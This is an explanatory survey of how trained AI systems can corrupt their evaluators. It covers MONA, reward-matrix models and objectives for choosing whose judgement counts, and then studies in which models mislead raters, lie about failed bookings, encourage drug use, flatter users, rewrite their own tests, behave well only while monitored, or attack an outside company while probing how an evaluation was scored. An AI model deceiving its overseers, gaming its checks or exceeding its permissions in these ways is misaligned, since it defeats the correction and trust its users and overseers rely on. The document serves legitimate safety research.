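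Rohin Shah, who had doubted that delegation would help against agents that exploit their rewards, later helped lead a project that combines a short horizon with approval. *MONA* (Shah, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under this method, the agent maximises approval over only the next *h* steps, and *h* can be as small as 1. The overseer looks further ahead when giving approval, so the agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later.

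Suppose a message would lower the user's approval of the assistant by 0.1 today but make her rate its next ten replies 0.2 too high. Over eleven steps the message gains 1.9, so an assistant that plans that far ahead learns to send it. With a horizon of one step (*h* = 1), the assistant counts only the loss of 0.1 and has no incentive to send it. The user doesn't have to recognise the message as manipulation, as long as she sees no good reason to send it.

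*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined one of the MONA project's three test environments, a four-by-four grid in which an agent must put an object in a box while a camera watches. The agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera. In the data that the original researchers released, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA and perfect approval, the agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of cases.

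A real overseer would make mistakes, so Heath replaced the approval with the output of trained classifiers. The best of these runs produced no cheating, but only 11.9 percent intended behaviour. His runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he attributes the poor performance to too little training. The absence of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either.

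How the overseer decides what to approve also matters. If she approves of whatever has led to high rewards in the past, her approval for blocking the camera will include the later gain from scoring twice, and the training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. Shah and colleagues expected safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes, but left measuring how quickly to others.

A short horizon doesn't prevent tampering when the agent can tamper immediately. In the apple task, Uesato and colleagues found that the agents with approval but no decoupling made no detours to reach the blocks, yet tampered with any they met on the way. MONA would have the same problem with a single message that both manipulates the user and raises her score for that message. If she loses her judgement by accident, MONA doesn't lead the agent to plan to exploit this, but the agent will still learn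 from whatever she approves.

### Agents that avoid changing themselves

All of these designs specify what the agent maximises. If Alex Turner is right that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal, a trained agent might avoid corrupt states for its own reasons. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has described how this could happen.

Suppose that early in training the assistant earns reward only by helping its user. Because reward and helpfulness coincide, the assistant may come to value helpfulness, reward or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it values helpfulness and understands how it learns, it can foresee that manipulating the user would bring a large reward, and that learning from this reward would make it care less about helping her. That gives it a reason to deliberately leave manipulation unexplored, much as a person might refuse a highly addictive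 drug for fear of no longer caring about anything else.

One objection is that reward rarely matches the intended task so closely. If people rate the assistant, it can almost always do slightly better by working out what they will rate highly, so training may keep pushing it towards pursuing the ratings themselves. Byrnes's account is more plausible where reward departs from the task only in rare and extreme situations, such as when the agent takes over the reward channel. Byrnes replied that other features of training could still favour an agent that values the task, even if one that values reward earns slightly more.

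An agent's incentives also depend on how it is trained. Suppose an agent likes raspberries but would earn more reward for blueberries. If it learns continuously from each experience, it should avoid blueberries, because the reward for eating them would change its taste. If training instead compares whole episodes and keeps the policies that earned the most reward, the agent should collect blueberries, so that training preserves the policy that likes raspberries. By the same reasoning, an assistant that values helpfulness might manipulate its user to remain helpful later.

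An agent disposed to avoid such changes will protect whatever values it has. An assistant that values flattery can foresee that honest feedback would change that, and it has the same reason to avoid the feedback. Byrnes is glad that agents might be able to avoid corrupting their own reward, but very unhappy that they might lock in their values before those values are exactly what the programmers want. The agent in the grid that avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks behaves this way.

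This disposition could be helpful or harmful when a user's ratings change. If a stroke leaves a user giving five stars to everything, an assistant that values helpfulness has a reason to alert the designers before her ratings retrain it. But an assistant that values flattery has a reason to report a healthy user as impaired when she starts giving it lower ratings. The designers would have to examine the user to find out which assistant they had.

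## When does influencing an evaluator become corrupting one?

A doctor who examines the user for a stroke knows what to look for, but it is much less clear what the designers should look for if they suspect that the assistant has talked her into her high ratings, because people also change their minds for good reasons. The scrambled brain in Kosoy's question to Shah is an easier case, since nobody would take that person's ratings seriously. Most influence on an evaluator is milder, and some of it is part of the assistant's job.

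### Seven ways to change a rating

Suppose the user wants to approve every email before it goes out, and gives two stars whenever the assistant sends one without asking. The assistant would earn more if she stopped minding. It could bring this about in several ways:

1. It shows her that she approved its last 200 drafts without changing a word.
2. It sets out the case for and against checking, and leaves the decision to her.
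3. It sets out only the case against checking.
4. It tells her that someone with her gifts shouldn't waste time on routine mail.
5. It takes over a little more of her correspondence each month, until she no longer knows her clients well enough to judge a reply.
6. It gets her to take a drug that makes her content with everything.
7. It alters her brain directly, so that unchecked emails please her.

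Each time, she ends up giving five stars to emails she never approved. Almost everyone would accept the record of 200 drafts as honest influence and reject the alteration of her brain, but people will disagree about where influence becomes corrupting.

The cases on the list differ partly in how well her ratings still respond to the quality of the work. After seeing the record, she would still give one star if an unchecked email insulted a client. If she depended on the assistant, she might not notice the insult, and if she were drugged, she wouldn't mind it. Losing this responsiveness comes close to the definition of a corrupt state, because observed reward then differs from true reward. But responsiveness can't be the whole test, because someone who has become a conspiracy theorist may still carefully distinguish better conspiracy videos from worse ones, by a standard that the person who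 converted him would have chosen.

### Tests that fail on their own

A corrupt state is also a trap if the change is permanent, but permanence does not separate corruption from honest influence. If the assistant finds out that the user's business partner is stealing from her and tells her, that is honest influence, even though she can never go back to trusting him. Flattery or a sedative would corrupt her judgment, though usually only temporarily.

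Consent doesn't separate influence from corruption either. A volunteer who agrees to take a disabling drug isn't wronged, but her ratings are still useless. And the user never agreed to hear about her partner. A user's consent can also result from the influence it is supposed to justify. As she becomes dependent on the assistant, she agrees to every transfer of work, and by the last one she is relying on the assistant's own account of how well things are going.

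Concealment doesn't settle whether influence is corrupting, though it looks like a more promising test because people who know that someone is trying to influence them can resist. The household robot that threatens to break its owner's vinyl records hides nothing, and flattery often works on people who recognise it. Conversely, a tutoring program that starts with easy exercises to build a pupil's confidence can be harmless even if she doesn't notice.

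Another test is whether the influence works through the person's reasoning or bypasses it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, mention cases that are hard for this test in both directions. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects on the body work on fear and may tell a smoker nothing new, yet they don't clearly manipulate him. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane, on the other hand, can tell him about real, recent crashes. The friend then reasons from true statements, but the choice of statements has settled his conclusion in advance, as it does for the user when the assistant gives her only one side of the case.

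The remaining test, whether the user later approves of the influence, is unreliable. The drug that makes her content with everything also makes her content with having taken it. And people sometimes wish they had never learned an unwelcome truth, but that doesn't mean whoever told them corrupted their judgement.

Designers could require an influence to pass all of these tests, but that would prevent the assistant from telling the user about the theft. If they require only some, they have to use something other than the tests to decide which ones matter in which cases.

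### Manipulation by an AI system

Carroll, Chan and their co-authors ask what it would mean for an AI system to manipulate people when nobody designed it to. They draw on philosophers' accounts of manipulation between humans and group possible definitions around four concepts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

In a review of the philosophical literature, Robert Noggle lists three common ways to characterise manipulation: as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Such an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and internet posts, without being rewarded for using them, and a system with an incentive may never learn to act on it.

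*Intent* is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Daniel Susser and his colleagues define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Under Marcia Baron's weaker definition, a manipulator must be pursuing an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but need not be aware of manipulating anyone. Her definition seems to fit an assistant that learned from star ratings better than Susser's does. But any definition based on intent is hard to apply to software. One proposal counts a result as intended if the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. To check foresight, researchers would need access to the system's model of the world, which they can't read directly from a language model.

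Carroll and colleagues also consider a system that does something covert and harmful while exploring. They find it too lax to call this manipulation, even if the system had an incentive, because it happened by accident. The accident makes no difference to the reward channel, since an impaired user's ratings are equally false either way. Whether a state is corrupt depends on what has happened to the evaluator, not on the facts about the manipulator that a definition of manipulation must include. Incentive and intent do help predict whether the corruption will happen again.

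*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. If she is aware and meaningfully assents, the paper calls it persuasion, and if she is aware and does not assent, coercion. It is less clear what she has to be aware of, since she might know that the assistant is running but not how its developers trained it. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable, because the question encourages them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define manipulation, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire.

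The last concept, *harm*, requires a comparison. According to one definition the paper cites, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. If the baseline is her initial state, all learning becomes suspect. If the baseline is an estimate of how she would have changed without the system, that problem goes away, but she might have become more extreme in her politics, and somebody has to decide whether that is a good standard. Some researchers avoid such judgements by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. A program that teaches mathematics would then be manipulative, since its purpose is to change what pupils believe.

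Hidden influence is still a common definition of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface meant to expose manipulative tactics to the user, defines manipulation as covert steering toward an objective the user can't see, and measures its effect by the shift in her beliefs. That measure is reasonable in an experiment where the researchers have made the AI manipulative. Elsewhere, a shift in belief shows only that something has influenced her, and seeing the record of 200 drafts would also shift her beliefs.

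For recommender systems, Carroll, Chan and their co-authors suggest asking people for their views both before and after the system influences them. A social network could ask its users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. A user who was drugged would approve afterwards, but her earlier answer would reveal the drug's effect. The method is weaker against dependence that develops slowly if each "before" question comes after the user's preferences have already shifted during the previous month.

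### When nobody attacks

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has argued that people's values may fail even when nobody is trying to change them. An image classifier can be accurate on pictures like those it learned from but fail badly on others, including *adversarial examples*, which somebody has altered to fool it. Dai suspects that human values similarly make sense in a small range of familiar situations and may produce nearly random judgements outside it.

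A well-meaning AI could take people out of that region by giving them so much power so fast that their moral development could not keep up, or by offering them pleasures that some part of the mind can't resist. Even a sincere attempt to work out what people most want could amount to a search for adversarial examples, because people's judgement is imperfect and the option they rate highest may well be one they have misjudged.

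Dai's second problem is deliberate attack, in which one person uses an AI to change another person's values. The attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new values. The defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, which nobody knows how to do in general. She could block all outside messages, but then she would stop learning from other people. Someone who is already certain of a few simple values loses little by doing this, so Dai expects such people to have the advantage.

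One commenter thought the comparison with classifiers was weaker than it seems, because explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one humans evolved in, while a classifier can fail on an image almost identical to one it has seen. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said that both may err in the same direction. Dai added that a safeguard that usually works against other people might fail against something much better at searching for weaknesses.

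Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong, since they are the standard the AI is supposed to act by. Dai had no definitive answer, but it did not seem right to treat random reactions to an alien situation as someone's real values. Values about familiar things, or values with a good philosophical justification, seemed less arbitrary to Dai than one produced by a cosmic ray hitting the brain.

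In April 2019, Kosoy agreed that people's judgement may fail critically outside the space of what is "comprehensible" to them, and called this a special case of a corrupt state. Delegation would then protect against it, provided that the advisor herself stays within that space. But she may not recognise where that space ends. For example, if someone offers her a strange and wonderful new way of life, her judgement may already be failing when she decides to take a closer look.

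Dai's problem also raises a difficulty for defining true reward by what the designers intend. In an alien situation, the user is sober and the channel is undamaged, but the designers never had any view of what she ought to say, so there may be no true reward for her rating to differ from. This matters especially for exploration, because an agent explores to reach new situations.

### Letting every state judge all the others

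Kosoy's earlier models treated corruption as either present or absent, or as varying along a single scale. In a later note, Kosoy suggested a model without such a variable. In this model, a person has a different reward function in every state, and each function scores all the states, including the one she is in. The scores form a *reward matrix*, r(s, t), where *s* is the state she judges from and *t* is the state she judges.

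Take two states, one in which the user is unaltered and one in which something has altered her mind.

| Who judges | Value of staying unaltered | Value of being altered |
|---|---|---|
| The unaltered person | 0.6 | 0 |
| The altered person | 0.2 | 1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward is scored only by the person as she is at the time. It gets 0.6 per step while she is unaltered and 1 once she is altered, so it alters her at the first opportunity and gains 0.4 on every later step. A corrupt reward MDP avoids this result by assuming that the unaltered person's scores, 0.6 and 0, are the true rewards, but the matrix doesn't include that assumption.

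Kosoy instead treats the situation as a game in which a different player controls the action in each state, and looks for a *Nash equilibrium*. This is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Suppose each version of the user can stay as she is or switch to the other state. The unaltered player gets 0.6 per step by staying. If she switches and the altered player stays, she gets 0 from then on by her own scores. The altered player gets 1 per step by staying and 0.2 if she switches back for good. Both therefore stay, and with these numbers no other pair of choices is an equilibrium.

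Under Kosoy's measure, the agent's regret is the most that any player could gain by changing her choice. When the reward-maximising agent alters the user, its regret measured by observed reward is zero. Under Kosoy's measure, its regret is close to 0.6 if future rewards count almost as much as present ones, because the unaltered player gets almost nothing when she could have had 0.6 per step.

The model can also handle slow corruption without specifying where corruption begins. Suppose there is a middle state in which the user has become fond of flattery, and each player can either stay or move one state further. The unaltered player values this middle state at 0.7, slightly more than the 0.6 she gives her present state, but she still values full alteration at 0. The player in the middle state values it at 0.7 and full alteration at 0.8, so she will move on. For the unaltered player, accepting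 the flattery would therefore gain 0.1 for one step and then lose 0.6 on every later step. An agent acting for her does better to refuse, unless she cares so little about the future that γ is below 1/7.

But under the same equilibrium, if a stroke has altered the user, the agent will leave her that way, since she now prefers it. The matrix is also hard to learn. In the simplest version Kosoy describes, the agent learns on each visit to a state how the user in that state values the states visited before. To find out that the unaltered user gives alteration a 0, the agent would have to alter her, restore her, and then ask. Kosoy also mentions a version with delegation, in which the advisor acts on the reward function of her current state, so the unaltered user could show that she disapproves of the alteration by avoiding it. Kosoy proposed all this as a direction for research and had not proved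 a regret bound for it.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar model. It adds the person's *cognitive state* to an MDP, meaning anything that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs, preferences and moods. The AI's actions can change her cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to all the reward functions the person might come to have. The example of the altered user is normatively ambiguous.

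Kosoy gives each version of the person control over her own state, whereas Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in search of one that the AI could maximise throughout. The table applies each objective to the numbers above, assuming that the user starts out unaltered and would stay that way without the assistant.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
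| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Alters her |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back on everything | Alters her |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been at each moment without the AI | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not change how she develops | Leaves her alone |
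| Myopic | The person now, about the next step only | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | One version that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version, and none may do worse than with an inactive AI | Leaves her alone |

The two objectives that alter her resemble ones already in use. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use real-time reward, since they count each click as it happens. Developers often train chat models by having people compare finished answers, which is closer to final reward because the answer has already influenced the person judging it. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chat models flatter people.

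Five of the objectives leave the user unaltered, but whether that is a good result depends on what the two states are. Suppose "unaltered" means drinking heavily and "altered" means sober after treatment. The drinker gives her present life 0.6 and sobriety 0, and once sober she gives drinking 0.2 and sobriety 1. These are the same numbers as before, so the same five objectives leave her drinking, and so does Kosoy's equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an AI that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the first step and then loves the result, so maximising real-time reward favours converting him as soon as the AI looks three steps ahead. The same mathematics can also describe a case in which the influence seems desirable, so they conclude that the formal description sometimes can't determine what the AI should do.

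Some of the cautious objectives aren't reliably cautious. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. An AI that maximises initial reward pushes him into it and keeps him there, although he is miserable by his own later judgement. The natural-shifts objective can have the same result. A myopic recommender has an incentive to show clickbait, which gets the next click but erodes the user's trust over time. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for that reason.

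Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, an objective that permits only policies that every version of the person considers at least as good as an inactive AI. Among those, it picks one that no other permitted policy could improve on for one version without making another worse off. It is the only one of the eight objectives that guarantees the AI will leave no version of the person worse off. In many settings, however, the only policy it permits is to do nothing. Designers who want the AI to do more have to decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk getting it wrong. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where no action is welcome to every version, designers might ask whether to build the system at all.

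Several of these objectives depend on knowing what the person would have been like without the AI. Researchers can try to estimate this for a single user and a single assistant. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a comment on Dai's problem, points out that the question gets harder as AI systems become part of society, because by then they will have influenced everyone's values in many ways. It adds that the same change in values can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another.

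The model also can't directly express what someone thinks of how she changes. The user might be happy to stop checking her email if the assistant persuaded her fairly, but horrified if it used a drug to get the same result. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the transition from one cognitive state to another, which would capture this difference. Kosoy's matrix would need something similar, since it scores only states and not the route to them, unless each state includes a record of how she got there.

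### Can there be a rule without an edge?

The instruction "never explore corrupt states" is clear only if we know which states are corrupt. If every change in the user's judgement counted as corruption, the assistant could never show her anything she didn't already know.

Designers might try to limit how far her judgement may move. Suppose she values checking her email at 0.6, and the assistant may not shift this value by more than 0.05 from where it stood a month earlier. It can still bring the value down to 0 within a year. Measuring the limit from her original value would stop the drift at 0.55, but it would also prevent the record of 200 drafts from changing her mind any further. A limit that prevents slow manipulation will also prevent slow learning, unless it takes account of how the change came about.

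Some rules are useful even when the line between influence and corruption is unclear. Speed limits are worth having even though nobody knows the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. Similarly, the designers can forbid the assistant to drug its user or alter her brain without first deciding whether compliments are corrupting. They lose very little by doing so, because the assistant has almost no legitimate reason to do either, and they can leave the exceptions to the user and her doctor.

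For flattery and one-sided argument, a ban on states is too blunt, but a ban on experiments might work. The assistant could try a new layout for the user's inbox to see whether it saves her time, but it could not test which messages make her more generous. Because this rule depends on the purpose of a trial, it doesn't require a line between harmless and corrupting amounts of influence. However, standard reinforcement learning can't satisfy the rule. Each reply that the user rates is also a small experiment in what raises her ratings, and the assistant learns from the result even if the reply pleased her more without serving her better.

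## Do trained systems corrupt their evaluators in practice?

Language models have learned to mislead the people who rate them and to rewrite the programs that score them, mostly in experiments designed to test whether they would. The human raters made more mistakes or changed their minds about a political question, but none of this research involved physically altering their brains. The closest match to Kosoy's scrambled evaluator is a test program that a model has rewritten so that every answer passes.

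### Raters who accept more wrong answers

Chat models usually go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements. The first model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour answers that merely look right, the reward model will give those answers high scores too.

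Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affects people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through a freelancing site, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

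| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general-purpose reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly did. After RLHF, the model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented statistics and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which incorrect programs often passed. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used their full three minutes on the questions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

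When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was probably the cause. A rater who believes an invented statistic gives a false reward, which makes the state corrupt. This can happen even though nothing is wrong with her mind and she could correct herself if someone showed her the evidence. The study used small models and tight time limits, and evaluators with more time or expertise might be harder to fool.

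### Users who are easier to please

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but a user reveals a lot about herself in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user discussed a personal problem with a chatbot acting as a therapist. In another, she asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and she could not see the failure.

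The booking assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The therapy assistant learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them and kept giving everyone else suitable advice.

Manipulation can raise the average reward even when few users are susceptible to it. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.6 from every user, while a manipulative one earns 1 from susceptible users and 0 from the rest. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, honesty earns an average of 0.6 and manipulating everyone earns 0.02. Manipulating only the susceptible users and being honest with the rest earns 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.608, which is a tiny gain over honesty, but nothing in the reward penalizes it.

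Standard tests for flattery and toxic language could not distinguish this model from the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on those tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking instead.

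No real users took part, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would give such feedback.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered real users, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, training for the update had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The company's tests before release had looked good, and users who tried the update early seemed to like it. This explanation is the developer's diagnosis and was not tested in a controlled experiment, but it fits what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

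### Good answers that carry a bias

A model can also distort its training even when the raters judge every answer sensibly. In RLHF, people compare answers written by the model and record which is better but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed how this can go wrong. They first trained a model to respond to prompts containing a certain common phrase with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that did not.

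Another language model then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 percent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12 percent only the rejected one did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36 percent and 1.3 percent. The reward model learned to reward the keyword as well as quality, and after further training the share of answers containing it rose from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent. However, when two answers had otherwise similar content, the ranking model usually ranked the one without the keyword higher.

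Hahm and colleagues also amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexist claims and self-preservation. For these, they generated up to 16 answers to each prompt and selected the one with the highest reward. The same selection still raised the keyword's frequency from 11 to 33 percent when they weakened the link between the keyword and quality, but did not raise it when they removed the link.

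The researchers built this link into the model and leave open whether ordinary training would produce one. Despite the word "tampering" in the title, the model needs no plan and no awareness that it is in training. The case is closer to misspecification than to a damaged channel, since the raters answered the question they were asked. But engineers could not find the fault by reading the reward function, because it is a large neural network.

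### How far a conversation can move someone

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model could change a person's mind if someone told it to try, which the experiments above do not show. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first two, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the human persuaders' effect, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

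| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people who argued in these two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. In a later experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

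The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Before that, it had produced 294 words almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which including more facts persuaded people more than personalisation or a larger model did.

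Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade people and measured their opinions about policy, not their ratings of the AI's own work. The results therefore show that the AI can persuade people, but not that it tends to use this ability on evaluators. They do suggest that when evaluators must talk to the system they judge, designers could limit how much and how fast it can write as a precaution.

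### Programs that score a model's work

A model can corrupt a program more easily than a person if it can edit the program. An early experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model that had learned to flatter would go on to alter its own reward. They trained the model on a series of tasks with deliberately exploitable rewards and gave it a hidden space to reason in. Williams and colleagues note that tampering appeared only in very rare cases. The model altered files that defined a reward function, but Hahm and colleagues point out that the actual training did not use those files.

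In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a wider effect of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting a fault in how it is calculated. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, concerns a model they trained in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real systems. *Emergent misalignment* is misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow kind of training to unrelated situations. According to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study found that a model that exploits its reward in one area can acquire more strategic misbehaviour, such as appearing to comply only while it is monitored.

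The effect may depend on how the model is trained. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned some ways to exploit its rewards and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become misaligned more broadly. That model was trained only with reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic's researchers had also trained theirs on synthetic documents. This could explain the different results, but two separate experiments are not enough to show that it does.

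*From Rebound to Remedy* describes two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, that overwrote their own tests during training. The experimenters gave both models programming problems and never suggested changing the tests, but from the first training step a large share of the models' attempts rewrote them. Most of these attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained real checks that the models' solutions could not pass. After about ten steps the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, but after about 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. This happened in all five runs of each model.

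The models relapsed because they earned too little reward from solving problems honestly. When the problems were easier, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly, but the smaller model still relapsed. Limiting the number of correct solutions that counted towards training made both models relapse sooner.

The training method helps explain this. It compares 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the average. An attempt earned 0.5 if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Suppose all 16 compile and one passes by rewriting the tests. Its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average if the other 15 fail, but only 0.9 above if eight of them pass honestly. The hack is therefore reinforced more than four times as strongly when all the other attempts fail.

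By the end of training, the larger model rewrote its tests on 99.9 percent of new problems and the smaller one on 78.9 percent. They had also stopped learning to program. Without access to the tests, the larger model solved 1.2 percent of the problems, while a copy trained without access solved 15.2 percent.

### How the models found the fault

Whether limits on exploration would have prevented any of this behaviour depends on how it first arose. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, it arose from random variation in the models' replies. The models had already been safety-trained and almost always behaved well at the start, and the training method explored only by sampling different replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, because small changes in wording that pleased a user slightly more could build on one another.

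Sampling can also find rare behaviour quickly. *From Rebound to Remedy* drew 256 answers at each of 200 training steps, or 51,200 in all. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a certain hack in each answer, the hack would have about a 99.4 percent chance of appearing at least once, and about a 92 percent chance with half as many answers. The paper's models were already inclined to rewrite the tests when training began, so finding that hack did not depend on a rare sample.

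Keeping the models out of the corrupt state during training worked much better. The experimenters trained copies of both models without access to the tests and granted access afterwards. The larger copy rewrote the tests on 2.5 percent of problems and the smaller on 1.9 percent. Most of the test rewriting therefore came from being rewarded in the corrupt state, which supports the case for keeping a learning agent out of such states.

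Restricting exploration could not have protected the raters in Wen and colleagues' study, because a model that must argue for its answers cannot avoid states in which someone might believe a bad argument. It would not have helped in Hahm and colleagues' experiment either, because the model produced the biased answers from the start.

An agent that never visits a seriously corrupt state during training might still be ready to exploit it, because it has generalised from milder cases. When Beigi and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the scoring of code, it also became more sycophantic, although they had not rewarded it for sycophancy. The rate at which it abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training a model to be sycophantic likewise raised its rate of cheating on coding tasks from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Designers who guard only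 the most dangerous states could therefore miss what the agent is learning in harmless ones.

An agent might also find a fault in its scorer by reasoning, without having tried anything similar. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had attacked an outside company during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. A limit on random exploration would not stop an agent from investigating its scorer on purpose.

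The older experiments offer less evidence of deliberate planning. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it was often willing to deceive the user for their supposed benefit. It rarely stated an explicitly harmful motive. This written reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply, and the model had learned the behaviour without it, since the researchers did not use written reasoning during training.

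### Exposing a model to faults on purpose

Several of these experiments deliberately let a model exploit a corrupt evaluator, something a cautious agent should avoid, so that people could study the result. They learned that a shortage of honest reward can trigger hacking, and that hacking can leave a recognisable trace inside the model.

*From Rebound to Remedy* compares the model's internal activity on 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming. One sentence in each pair describes taking an illegitimate shortcut, and the other describes doing the job properly. The comparison gives a numerical measure of "shortcut" thinking. Given one hacking attempt and one other attempt, this measure ranked the hacking attempt higher about 97 percent of the time. Measures of verbosity, formality and coding style did little better than chance.

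Wen and colleagues' results suggest that such measures may not work elsewhere. They tested a similar detector that had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on their own model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF. Faults that researchers plant for an experiment may leave different traces from faults that emerge unintentionally in training.

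Beigi and colleagues trained one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model by any means, while a second program, the Auditor, learned to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity. In a balanced sample of high-scoring answers, the reward barely distinguished genuine answers, which averaged 0.91, from exploits, which averaged 0.89. The Auditor's average confidence that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits.

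The Hacker enters the corrupt states so that another model does not have to learn from them. Keeping the two models separate matters because the spread from coding to sycophancy suggests that a model used for such searches would be unsuitable for release.

This kind of containment suits a test script much better than a person. Researchers can repeat a trial thousands of times on copies of the script and use hidden tests to check which solutions work. They cannot reset a person, and if her judgment is impaired, there might be no independent record of how she would otherwise have judged.

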